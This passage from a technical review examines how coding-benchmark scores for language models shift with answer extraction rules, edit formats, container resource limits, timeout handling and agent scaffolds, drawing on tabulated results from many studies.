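| Original | 1 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Ordinary training | 1 | 47.5 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Corrective training | 1 | 53.0 | 72.5 | 73.2 |
| Original | 4 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| Ordinary training | 4 | 46.0 | 60.9 | 61.6 |
| Corrective training | 4 | 51.8 | 62.3 | 70.7 |

After one round, the original model ranked first on raw scores and last on repaired scores. Fences were rare in the benchmarks other than HumanEval+, and the average scores on those benchmarks without repair were 53.3% for the original model, 59.2% for ordinary training and 69.9% for corrective training. This order matches that of the repaired scores, which is good evidence that the repair removed a measurement error.

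After four rounds, the corrective version had put a fence in the first blank line of 221 of its 511 HumanEval+ programs. The rule of cutting at the first fence left nothing of these programs, so all 221 failed. The version's HumanEval+ score fell from 74.2% after one round to 37.5% after four, which made the extra rounds appear to worsen its code.

To find out how much of this fall was real, the researchers re-scored the programs with the third rule, which deletes lines that begin with a fence, along with any other fence markers, and keeps the code around them. This gave HumanEval+ scores of 77.2% after one round and 70.1% after four. Some programs still had a line containing only `python`, the language label from the fence, and all of them failed. Deleting that line too raised the scores to 78.7% and 75.6%, so the extra rounds lowered the score by about 3 points instead of 37.

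The researchers used the third rule only for this diagnosis because they had written it after finding the problem. They kept the original rule for their main results, even though the third rule favoured their own method. This is a sensible precedent. Their experience also shows that a rule meant to be fair can still be wrong. They had counted how many programs contained fences but had not checked where the fences were. Counting the programs that the original rule left empty would have exposed the fault, again without anyone looking at a score.

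*Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* tested two diffusion models on four benchmarks and ran the standard scoring scripts on the raw outputs. Dream 7B's result on HumanEval was around 8% below the published one, so the researchers extracted the function from those outputs. They left the outputs from the other seven combinations of model and benchmark unprocessed.

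This method finds only errors that make a score disagree with a published score. It would miss a similar fault if nobody had published a score, or if the fault raised the score. The published score may also depend on its own repairs. The choice did little harm here, because the study compares ways of generating text from the same model and scores them all the same way.

Zhang and colleagues also asked LLaDA-8B and four further-trained versions of it to write whole programs for 378 problems from MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP. The original model scored 38.1% when the harness only removed fences and 52.9% when it also ran a clean-up program on the extracted code. The four trained versions gained between 0 and 6.4 points. The original model probably gained more because it marked the end of its program on only 215 of the 378 problems, while each trained version did so on at least 376. The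 clean-up also reversed whether ordinary or corrective training scored higher on both training collections, but the differences were at most 4 points and not statistically significant.

### Keeping a record of how the code was found

Researchers can re-score outputs only if they have saved enough information. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* logs the extraction method for 22,140 answers from five OpenAI models. With such a log, researchers can re-score the answers with JSON repair switched off, or count how many passing answers needed it. The paper doesn't report those counts, and its only re-scoring result is a near-zero pass rate for JSON answers with uncorrected line breaks.

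The log could also explain why, in the study, the reasoning model o3-mini solved only 59.8% of the HumanEval+ problems with a plain prompt but about 88% when the prompt required JSON or XML. The researchers suggest that a required structure suits a model that reasons before it answers. Another possibility is that the harness had trouble finding the code in o3-mini's unstructured answers. In those answers, the harness first looks for fences and then tries to identify function definitions by their indentation, which is less reliable than reading a named field. If most of the failures on the plain prompt came from the indentation method, the low score would be partly an extraction error.

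### Correcting generated tests by hand

Of the kinds of repair in this section, only manual repair has before-and-after results for well-known commercial models. *MultiFileTest* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models, including Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5-mini, on writing unit tests for 60 small software projects in Python, Java and JavaScript. Each project has several files that depend on one another.

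This study scores generated tests rather than tasks solved. The executability rate is the share of projects whose generated tests run at all. The correctness rate is the share of generated tests that are correct, and the coverage rates measure how much of the project's code the tests exercise. If a project's tests do not run, its correctness and coverage are zero, so one bad line at the top of a file can leave dozens of good tests without credit.

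On Python, this rule had a large effect on the comparison between models:

| Model | Projects where the tests ran (%) | Correctness rate (%) | Correctness rate divided by the share that ran (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 85 | 77 | 91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70 | 64 | 91 |
| OpenAI o1 | 65 | 60 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 60 | 53 | 88 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 65 | 47 | 72 |

The last column, calculated from the published figures, estimates how good each model's tests were in the projects where they ran. Gemini's 17-point lead over o1 disappears in this column, so nearly all of it came from how often the tests ran. GPT-4-Turbo stays well behind, so its problems went beyond errors that stopped the tests from running. The calculation favours a model whose tests ran only on the easier projects, as does leaving failed answers out of the total.

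Wang and colleagues corrected the tests by hand and scored them again. Doctoral students in computer science fixed errors that stopped the tests from running and single mistakes that made many tests fail. Examples include an import with the wrong location for a project file and a missing NumPy import. The students changed only what the project's code determined, left the tests' logic alone, and edited between 2 and 6 lines per project on average. The researchers report that the models' ranking changed significantly after the fixes.

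Wang and colleagues built *MultiFileTest* to test whether models understand how a project's files depend on one another, so some of the import errors the students fixed may be failures the benchmark is meant to detect.

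## Experiments that change the format in which models write edits

In the experiments below, the model writes a new answer in each format, so the code itself can change. Re-scoring keeps the model's text fixed and changes only how the harness handles it. A model fixing the `running_cost` bug might write `round(total, 2)` in every format and get only the patch header wrong. It might also write different code in each format, because each one makes it write different text before the change.

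A score gap between two formats therefore combines differences in the code, differences in how it is packaged, and random variation. The most informative experiments separate these, for example by telling the model exactly which change to make.

### Three formats on 210 repair tasks

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) compared edit formats to choose one for an agent that fixes failing tests at Meta. The 210 tasks came from test failures that Meta's engineers had already fixed. A third of the fixes were under 10 lines long, a third were 10 to 40 lines and a third were longer. For each task, a Llama model turned the engineer's fix into two sets of instructions, one brief and one step by step. The model being tested received the file that needed changing and one set of instructions, and its edit had to make the failing test pass.

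The researchers compared ordinary patches (unified diffs), search-and-replace edits and "line diffs", which list only the added and deleted lines with their line numbers. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with brief instructions, followed by the percentage solved with detailed ones.

| Model | Unified diff | Line diff | Search-and-replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-405B | 26 / 30 | 20 / 26 | 42 / 53 |
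| iCodeLlama-70B | 16 / 23 | 16 / 22 | 43 / 51 |

For Llama-405B, switching from unified diffs to search-and-replace added 16 points with brief instructions and 23 with detailed ones. Using detailed instead of brief instructions added only 4 to 11 points. Llama-405B led the smaller model by 7 to 10 points with unified diffs, but the two scored about the same with search-and-replace. Meta had trained the smaller model to write search-and-replace edits, which partly explains why it did as well as Llama-405B in that format.

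Maddila and colleagues think search-and-replace suits LLMs because the search and replace blocks both contain plain code, like most of the code in the models' training data. In a unified diff, every line starts with an extra character, and the models sometimes gave line numbers that did not exist. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The solve rates also don't distinguish edits that failed to apply from edits that applied but were wrong. Even in the best format, with the right file and the steps written out, Llama-405B failed 47% of the tasks.

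### Diff-XYZ: writing down a change that the model already knows

*Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models handle edit formats without asking them to solve a programming problem. The benchmark has 1,000 real single-file changes in five programming languages. In the edit-writing task, the model sees the file before and after the change and has to express the difference in a given format. Software applies the answer to the old file, and the answer is correct if the result matches the new file, ignoring blank lines.

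The researchers tried two variants of the unified diff. One replaces the line numbers in each header with dots, and the other marks lines with ADD, DEL and CON instead of plus signs, minus signs and spaces. The table gives the percentage of correct results.

| Model | Unified diff | No line numbers | ADD, DEL, CON | Search-and-replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81 | 69 | 8 | 95 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82 | 83 | 66 | 94 |
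| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 76 | 36 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 30 | 1 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50 | 44 | 0 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 23 | 17 | 1 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 6 | 5 | 0 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Search-and-replace was best for every strong model. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that small open models gain little from any choice of format. This fits the smallest Qwen model, but the one with 7 billion parameters rose from 6% to 28%. The clearest exception is GPT-4.1-nano, a small commercial model, which did far better with unified diffs. It scored 21% when the prompt only described the unified diff format and 50% when the prompt also included an example.

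The best evidence that edit format alone can cause failure comes from GPT-4o. Glukhov and colleagues used F1, where 1 is a perfect match, to compare the added lines in each answer with those in the true change, including answers that could not be applied. GPT-4o scored 0.90 with unified diffs and 0.91 with search-and-replace, but 41% of its unified diffs produced the right file, compared with 73% of its search-and-replace edits.

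Removing the line numbers lowered the scores of both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o by more than 10 points, even though the software used them only to decide between two possible places for a hunk, which happened in fewer than 1% of cases. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that the numbers help a model write its hunks in file order.

Training also affects the results. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 on its own patch format, V4A. When the prompt asked for a unified diff without describing the format, more than half of the model's answers were in V4A and only 34% were correct. Adding a description of the unified format raised the share of correct answers to 76%.

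These models are from 2024 and 2025, and none of them reasoned before answering. Copying out a known change is also easier than fixing a bug. Glukhov and colleagues warn against reading the scores as predictions of performance in real use.

### Training a model on each format

A model may do badly in a format because its training data contained few examples of it. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Diff or Not to Diff?* by training copies of the same open models on different formats. They then averaged five scores from Python editing benchmarks.

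For unified diffs, they wrote a patch tool that skips the usual consistency checks. It makes the change at the line numbers in the header, whatever the file contains there. The header of the earlier patch for `running_cost` pointed to line 2. `git apply` rejected that patch, but this tool would have changed `running_sum`. For the other formats, the tool searches for the quoted code and fails if it finds no match or more than one.

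| Format | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 57.1 | 63.9 |
| Unified diff | 33.2 | 42.0 |
| Unified diff, with numbered lines in the prompt | 37.7 | 48.5 |
| Old and new lines, located by their text | 54.4 | 62.2 |
| Whole functions, located by their text | 57.3 | 64.9 |

Before training, the smaller model scored 48.7% when it wrote whole files. After it was trained to write unified diffs, it scored well below that, and numbering the lines in the prompt raised its score by only a few points.

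The tool applied nearly every unified diff because it had no checks that could fail. A program that checks Python code for errors then found significant damage in the results. An apply rate close to 100% can therefore simply mean that the tool accepts anything.

A supplementary experiment on the 7B model helps explain the 24-point gap between unified diffs and whole files. Cheng and colleagues kept the unified style, which mixes changed and unchanged lines, but located each hunk by its text instead of by line number. This raised the score by 12 points, to 45.1%. Writing out the complete old block and then the complete new one raised it another 9 points, to 54.4%. Most of the gap therefore came from relying on line numbers and interleaving old and new code, and training did not remove either problem.

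The unified diff was effectively a different format in this study than in *Diff-XYZ*, because Glukhov and colleagues' software mostly ignored the line numbers, while the tool here relied on them completely. A score for unified diffs is hard to interpret without a description of the program that applied them.

### One set of diffs, four ways of applying them

*Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (Davineni, 2026) measured how much the program that applies a model's edits matters, using configuration files for Kubernetes, software that runs containers on many machines. Each of 83 tasks asked the model to change one named value, such as a memory limit. Models attempted every task five times, giving 415 answers per format.

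Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 returned a correct whole file in 97.6% of its attempts, so it clearly understood the changes. When it had to write them as unified diffs, the result depended on the program that applied them. Davineni saved 415 of its diffs and applied each in several ways:

| Method | Applied (%) | Correct (%) | Applied wrongly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 |
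| Matching text anywhere in the file, if unique | 67.5 | 67.5 | 0 |
| `patch` with a fuzz of 3 | 96.4 | 82.4 | 14.0 |
| `patch` with a fuzz of 3, ignoring spaces | 96.4 | 76.1 | 20.2 |

This applies re-scoring to patches. Most of the rejected diffs had the right content but the wrong line numbers, so a benchmark that used exact matching would have scored Claude Sonnet 5 as barely able to edit a configuration file.

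The wrongly applied edits have the same cause as the misplaced `yield total`. One file contained many sections with identical lines such as `cpu: 100m`, and the program changed the wrong one without reporting an error. About 80 of the 83 tasks used this file, so the 14% rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary code. A benchmark gives zero to a refused edit and usually to a misplaced one, so looser matching can only improve the score. But a company that installs changes automatically would much prefer a refused edit to a misplaced one.

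Davineni compared these formats with his own tool, in which the model names the field and the new value and software makes the edit. But he corrected an error that favoured his tool. An early run limited each answer to 4,000 tokens, although the largest file needed about 9,300. Claude Sonnet 5's whole-file answers were cut off and scored 2.4% instead of 97.6%. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash also scored 2.4% on whole files, but that score was accurate, because the model rearranged the rest of the file while changing the one value.

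*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested edit formats without using models. Althoubi constructed 640 edits to Python files with known correct results, wrote each in several formats, and then changed the files slightly, as can happen between when an agent reads a file and when its edit arrives. After a one-line shift, edits that gave only line numbers damaged 99.1% of the files without producing an error. Search-and-replace edits with exact matching either worked or failed visibly. Looser matching made more of them succeed but put 2.3% of single edits and 39.3% of multi-part edits in the wrong place.

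`patch` misplaced none of Althoubi's unified diffs at a fuzz of either 0 or 2. Davineni found the opposite, probably because the fuzz was higher, the file was very repetitive and the model included little context in its diffs.

### Referring to lines by short hashes

Can Bölük (2026), in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, tried to combine the brevity of line numbers with a check that the line hasn't changed. When the model reads a file, his tool puts a line number and a short hash, a code calculated from the line's content, in front of each line. Line 12 of `totals.py` might appear as `12:f1|        yield total`, and the model can then ask to replace line `12:f1` without quoting it. If the line has changed since the model read it, the hash will almost certainly differ and the tool will reject the edit. With two-character hashes like those in his examples, a changed line would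 have the same hash about one time in 256.

Bölük took random files from React and introduced small bugs, such as a swapped operator, a true flipped to false or a missing early exit from a function. The model received a description of the bug, which in his example names both the file and the function. An attempt succeeded if the edited file matched the original after automatic formatting. Sixteen models tried each of 180 tasks three times with each of three editing tools, which used OpenAI's patch format, exact search-and-replace and hashes.

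Nearly every model scored worst with the patch format. Hashes matched or beat search-and-replace for most models, and the weakest models gained the most. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 went from 6.7% with patches to 68.3% with hashes. Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.3% with hashes, 5 points above its best result with another tool. Grok 4 Fast wrote 61% less text because it no longer had to repeat failed edits.

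Bölük designed one of the three tools he tested and maintains the coding agent he tested them in. He also chose the tasks and wrote the instructions for all three tools, with an incentive to polish those for his own most carefully. He published the code and the reports of each run, so others can check the work, but this does not replace an independent test. The tasks also favour a large effect because the bugs are mechanical and the description gives their rough location, so most of the remaining work is making the edit. The scoring compares files instead of running tests, so a correct fix that differs from the original counts as a failure.

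The advantage of hashes over search-and-replace is therefore the less certain result. The drop in some models' performance with OpenAI's patch format is much too large for these weaknesses to explain, and it is consistent with GPT-4.1's tendency to answer in the format it was trained on.

### Format violations under stricter instructions

A prompt can also make a model break a format by asking for too many other things. Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Capability*, gave six models 24 small tasks in a folder of twelve files, with three levels of instruction. The light version had two lines, and the balanced version added a four-step procedure and a list of the files the model could change. The strict version required six stages, from preliminary checks to a final report, and stated the success criteria.

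Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 95.8% of the tasks with light instructions, 58.3% with balanced instructions and 66.7% with strict ones. Qwen3.5-122B, an open model that reasons before answering, passed 87.5%, 75.0% and 91.7%, respectively. Of the two models' 26 failures under the balanced and strict instructions, 25 were format violations, meaning that the checker could not parse the answer in the required form. Typically, the models had surrounded the required data with a description of their work. When GPT-OSS-120B, the third capable model in the study, is included, format violations account for 27 of 30 failures.

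The violations were concentrated in tasks that asked for an answer in JSON. On the code-editing tasks, which involved changing or repairing a file, all three models passed every time at every level of instruction, although they had to put their edits between special markers. The study therefore supports only the claim that a long list of procedures can lead a model to write prose where a program expects data. Cho suggests extracting the JSON from the longer answers but did not try it, so it is unknown how many of the 25 contained a correct answer.

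Each combination of model and instructions was run only once, on 24 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the 58.3% result is roughly 37% to 78%. The evidence for the drop from 95.8% is much stronger than the evidence for the order of the balanced and strict versions.

### How often current models break an edit format

Published failure rates for edits vary greatly, partly because researchers count different things. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (2025) counted patches that did not apply or did not follow the unified format. *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) counted failed edits by agents working on SWE-bench Verified.

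| Model | Task and format | What went wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Unified diff, one value in a configuration file | 97.3% rejected by exact matching | Davineni |
| Grok 4 | OpenAI's patch format | 50.7% of patches failed | Bölük |
| GLM-4.7 | OpenAI's patch format | 46.2% of patches failed | Bölük |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Unfamiliar block format, one example given | 57.9% made no valid change | Cheng and colleagues |
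| GPT-5 | Unfamiliar block format, one example given | 7.0% made no valid change | Cheng and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | Text replacement by an agent | 0.85 failed edits per task | Kim and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Unified diff | 17 of 68 patches malformed | *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Unified diff | 5 of 68 patches malformed | *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* |
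| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Unified diff | 2 of 68 patches malformed | *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* |

The figures for the unfamiliar block format include answers that only repeated the original code, although Cheng and colleagues say that DeepSeek-V3.2 often wrote ordinary unified diffs instead. The harness behind Claude Sonnet 4's 7% fell back on `patch` with a fuzz of 5, whereas Davineni's exact matching rejected wrong line numbers, so the gap between that 7% and Claude Sonnet 5's 97% has little to do with one model being better than the other.

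None of these rates covers a leading model of late 2026. The newest models with relevant evidence are the eight tested in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Given one attempt at each of 46 security flaws, the models repaired 37.7% on average. Many of the failures were patches that did not apply, so this problem was evidently still common in 2026. Two simple aids, one for patches that failed to apply and one for finding the relevant code, raised the average to 66.0%, but the combined figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

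### Hidden skill or missing skill

Bölük argues that poor format handling hides coding skill, and that people who judge models by the resulting scores are "blaming the pilot for the landing gear". The evidence for this is strong when the change is known in advance. GPT-4o wrote the right lines in diffs that did not apply, and Claude Sonnet 5 made nearly every change correctly when it could return the whole file.

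Changing the edit format has a weaker effect on the scores of capable models that work as agents, because they see an error message and try again. Kim and colleagues gave agents tools that refer to functions and classes by name instead of by quoted text. GPT-5's failed edits fell by 88%, but its score on the 500 tasks rose only from 66.0% to 67.2%. GPT-5-nano gained far more, from 19.6% to 40.4%, mainly because the share of its runs that ended with no patch fell from 46.6% to 7.2%. Qwen3-8B also produced fewer empty patches, but its score did not improve.

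The new tools changed how agents read code as well as how they edited it. Removing only the editing tool lowered GPT-5-mini's score from 62.0% to 60.6%, while removing only the reading tool lowered it to 56.8%. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) also suggests that the edit format has a limited effect. Among five capable models, 64% to 69% of failed attempts had changed the right functions but still contained wrong code, which a better format would not fix.

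The opposite view is that producing an applicable edit is part of the skill. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) treats a patch as critically flawed if it cites a line number that was not in the prompt, mixes deletions with additions, or adds lines that duplicate the code just before them. A programmer who accepts such a suggestion gets either nothing or broken code. In *LLVM-Bench* (2026), which asks models to fix bugs in a large compiler project, only 35.8% of the incorrect patches could be applied. The rest would have left a user with no working change to review.

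But commercial tools also accept or repair many inexact edits. Barbaste and colleagues found that Google's Gemini CLI tries exact matching, then looser and looser matching, and finally asks an LLM to correct the edit. The research agent Ark, described in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), recalculates wrong line counts before it applies a patch. Whether an edit can be applied therefore depends on the tool, and few tools rely on exact matching of a single answer.

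It seems most sensible to judge the parts of an edit separately. Counting the lines in a hunk is not a programming skill. Choosing a quotation that occurs only once in the file is closer to one, because the model has to know what else the file contains. Repeating a line already in the file is a mistake in the code itself. A harness that corrects the line counts, rejects ambiguous matches and leaves duplicated lines in place would remove most of the measurement error without writing any of the solution.

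Such a harness would still favour models trained on the format it requires. Benchmark designers could let each model use its best format, but the highest of several scores is partly luck, particularly when the formats are nearly equal. To avoid this, they would have to choose each model's format on separate tasks and then score the model once.

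## Experiments that change the container or the agent scaffold

Some experiments keep the model and the tasks the same and change only the container's limits on memory, processor time and running time, or the scaffold through which the model works. If such a change moves a score by several points, a gap of that size between two models on a leaderboard may not reflect any difference between the models.

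### How much a score moves when nothing changes

Agents' scores vary even between runs with the same setup. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two scaffolds. A score based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting that should make a model's output most repeatable.

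*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares the effect of switching scaffolds with the variation between identical runs. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run unchanged altered the verdict on a median of 13% of tasks. Switching the scaffold also altered 13%, while switching the model altered 26%. Scores change less than this because many of the altered verdicts cancel out.

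The share of altered verdicts determines how small a difference a benchmark can detect. Suppose two runs disagree on a share d of n tasks, and their scores are close. The standard error of the difference between the scores is then about √(d/n). A researcher who uses the usual 5% significance test and wants to detect a real difference four times in five needs a difference of about 2.8 standard errors:

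smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(d / n)

Liu and Han measured d at about 0.14 for scaffold switches. With 445 tasks, the formula gives a smallest detectable difference of 5.0 points, close to the 5.2 from their exact calculation. With 100 tasks, it gives 10.5 points. Without averaging several runs, detecting a 2-point difference would take about 2,700 tasks, more than SWE-bench contains.

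The results for one of their models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, show how a single run can mislead. In its first run on the 445 tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference within that run. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

### Memory and processor limits

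In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described an effect the company had found by accident while running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, such as compiling a program. Anthropic's scores did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

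The cause was how the system enforced resource limits. Container software takes two settings for a resource such as memory: the amount it guarantees a container and the ceiling at which it kills the container. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount for each task, and Anthropic's system used that amount for both settings, so any container that exceeded it, even briefly, was killed. The company that runs containers for the official leaderboard lets them exceed the recommended amount temporarily.

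*AgentCgroup* (2026) measured the resources that coding agents use and found that memory use could change by up to 2.9 GB within one second. Nearly all memory bursts (98.5%) came while the agent was using a tool, for example to run tests or install packages.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no limits. The Claude model, scaffold and tasks stayed the same.

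| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| 3x | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within the noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Up to 3x, the extra resources mostly stopped containers from crashing. The score hardly changed because most of the attempts that had crashed were going to fail anyway. Above about 3x, extra resources began to make the tasks easier. Infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt that no longer crashed had passed, that would explain only 1.6 points of the rise, so the rest must have come from attempts that had failed at 3x without an infrastructure error.

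One task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing many data-analysis packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. The limit therefore affects both how well models do on average and which ones do well.

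The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic made ten attempts at each of 227 problems, and five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The effect went in the same direction for several Claude models, but Anthropic did not rigorously test other companies' models.

Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of container resources and a separate, higher ceiling, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of 3x meets this condition. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match. That threshold seems too low for single runs, since Liu and Han calculate that the smallest reliably detectable gap on 445 tasks is about 5 points even when the set-ups match.

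Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since changed its limits. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, version 2.1 corrected 28 of the 89 tasks, some of which had resource budgets too tight for valid solutions to finish. For version 4.0, released in August 2026, the maintainers used Anthropic's method to set time, processor and memory limits. Users now have to run the models again when the first part of the version number changes, but can re-score saved outputs when only the second part changes.

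A published limit may not be enforced. *AOS-Bench* (2026) set a limit of 8 GiB on each container and stated it in the model's prompt, but the system recorded the limit without enforcing it, and measurements showed containers using more.

Benchmarks also classify the same crash differently. Anthropic counted containers killed for exceeding their limits as infrastructure errors. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) excludes runs interrupted by an outside fault but scores runs in which the agent used up the memory. This rule is reasonable if the limit leaves room for short bursts. Under Anthropic's strictest setting, it would have counted short memory spikes against the model, even though a more lenient system allows them.

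### Time limits

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested models on 80 private tasks and cancelled any run that reached 1,200 seconds. The test harness then graded whatever patch the agent had produced. In 22 of the 81 graded runs that hit the limit, the agent had already produced a passing patch but was still working.

How a benchmark scores runs that hit the time limit can change the result of a comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 hit the limit in 32 of 160 runs with deepagents, a neutral scaffold that works with many companies' models, but only once with Anthropic's own scaffold. Eleven of the 32 patches passed, while the one from Anthropic's scaffold failed. Arjmandi counted the passing patches, which put deepagents ahead by 50.0% to 48.8%. Counting every cancelled run as a failure would cut deepagents' passes from 80 to 69, or 43.1%, and put Anthropic's scaffold ahead by more than 5 points.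 Arjmandi's design documents from June 2026 had planned to count timeouts as failures.

A longer time limit does not always raise the score much. When Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode on the 45 hard tasks, 12 attempts over two runs ended at the time limit. They repeated both runs with a limit of 10 hours instead of 96 minutes. No attempt timed out, but the number of passes rose only from 31 to 32 of 89. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows 8 hours for every task, which the leading models rarely or never use up.

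### A timeout that left programs running

A time limit can also fail to stop the program. The `docker` command is a client that asks a background service to start a container and passes on the output. If a test harness kills the client when time runs out, the service keeps the container running. When a model's `running_sum` contains an endless loop, the harness records a timeout and moves on, but the loop keeps using a processor and may slow a later, correct program past its own time limit.

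The harness therefore has to name the container and stop it explicitly:

```python
command = ["docker", "run", "--name", "task17", image, "python", "solution.py"]
try:
    subprocess.run(command, timeout=10)
except subprocess.TimeoutExpired:
    subprocess.run(["docker", "kill", "task17"])
```

Without the last two lines, Python kills the client after ten seconds and the container carries on.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, found this timeout fault in their own software in November 2026, after their experiment had finished. They had asked three models to rewrite programs that a software upgrade had broken. Each program ran in a new container with no network access, one processor and 512 MB of memory. Before the experiment, they had run 484 programs both inside and outside the containers to check that the containers did not affect the results. Every program received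 the same verdict both times, and the check did not reveal the fault.

The researchers then reran every saved program with corrected software, which killed timed-out containers and recorded each execution's duration. The software ran one container at a time so that programs could not slow one another, and it repeated any execution that timed out. The researchers planned to replace an original verdict only if the new one differed and timeouts explained the difference.

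Of 8,438 executions, 7 timed out. All seven came from one qwen3.6 program, which timed out again on the repeat because it contained an infinite loop. No verdict changed for any of the three models, so the original results stood. The fault did not affect the results here because only one program looped, but it could in a benchmark that runs many containers at once, or with a model that writes infinite loops more often.

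### Different scaffolds, same model

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a related benchmark. Every attempt had 15 minutes, and the instructions were nearly the same in all three scaffolds.

| Scaffold | Pass rate, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Pass rate, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
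|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |

Pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points within each model. Even the largest gap, between Goose and OpenCode on MiniMax, had a 95% interval of 0 to 18 points. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

The factor of 40 is probably too high. Goose's total for Qwen averages about 13,500 tokens per task, or 750 for each of its 18 turns. A scaffold normally sends the model its instructions and the conversation so far at every turn. Even the minimal mini-SWE-agent started at about 1,400 tokens per step in one of Liu and Han's tests, and that number grew by about 650 with each step. Goose's count therefore seems to omit much of the text that the model read. Vats and Golev also name differences in token counting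 as a possible cause of the gap. In Liu and Han's study, the most expensive scaffold cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models and three to four times as much with another.

The first version of Arjmandi's study also contained a counting error. It reported that the neutral scaffold cost 1.8 to 2.6 times as much per solved task, but the software had counted cached text (text the provider had stored from earlier turns) twice for that scaffold. Arjmandi found the error and withdrew the figures. The corrected ratios were 1.2 to 1.6.

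On pass rates, Arjmandi found differences of about one point between native scaffolds, which the model's own developer makes, and the neutral one:

| Model | Native scaffold | Neutral scaffold | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 points (−10.0 to +7.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 points (−4.4 to +6.9) |

Opus's native scaffold was 9.0 points worse on 61 tasks from software projects and 23.7 points better on 19 programming-contest problems. These differences nearly cancel in the average, which is weighted by the number of tasks. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so it is a hypothesis for another experiment to test. If it holds, the better scaffold for Opus depends on the mix of tasks, and an average near zero doesn't show how the scaffolds compare on either kind of work.

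### Why a scaffold can matter a lot or hardly at all

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found a much larger effect by changing how a scaffold handles a full context window, the maximum amount of text a model can read at once. The ordinary version kept the whole conversation and stopped when it no longer fitted. The modified version shortened old tool results as the window filled, keeping the beginning and end of each. It also intervened when the agent repeated a failing command and corrected some predictable command errors. Lewis ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the same 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks with three window sizes.

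| Context window (tokens) | Tasks solved, ordinary version | Tasks solved, modified version |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

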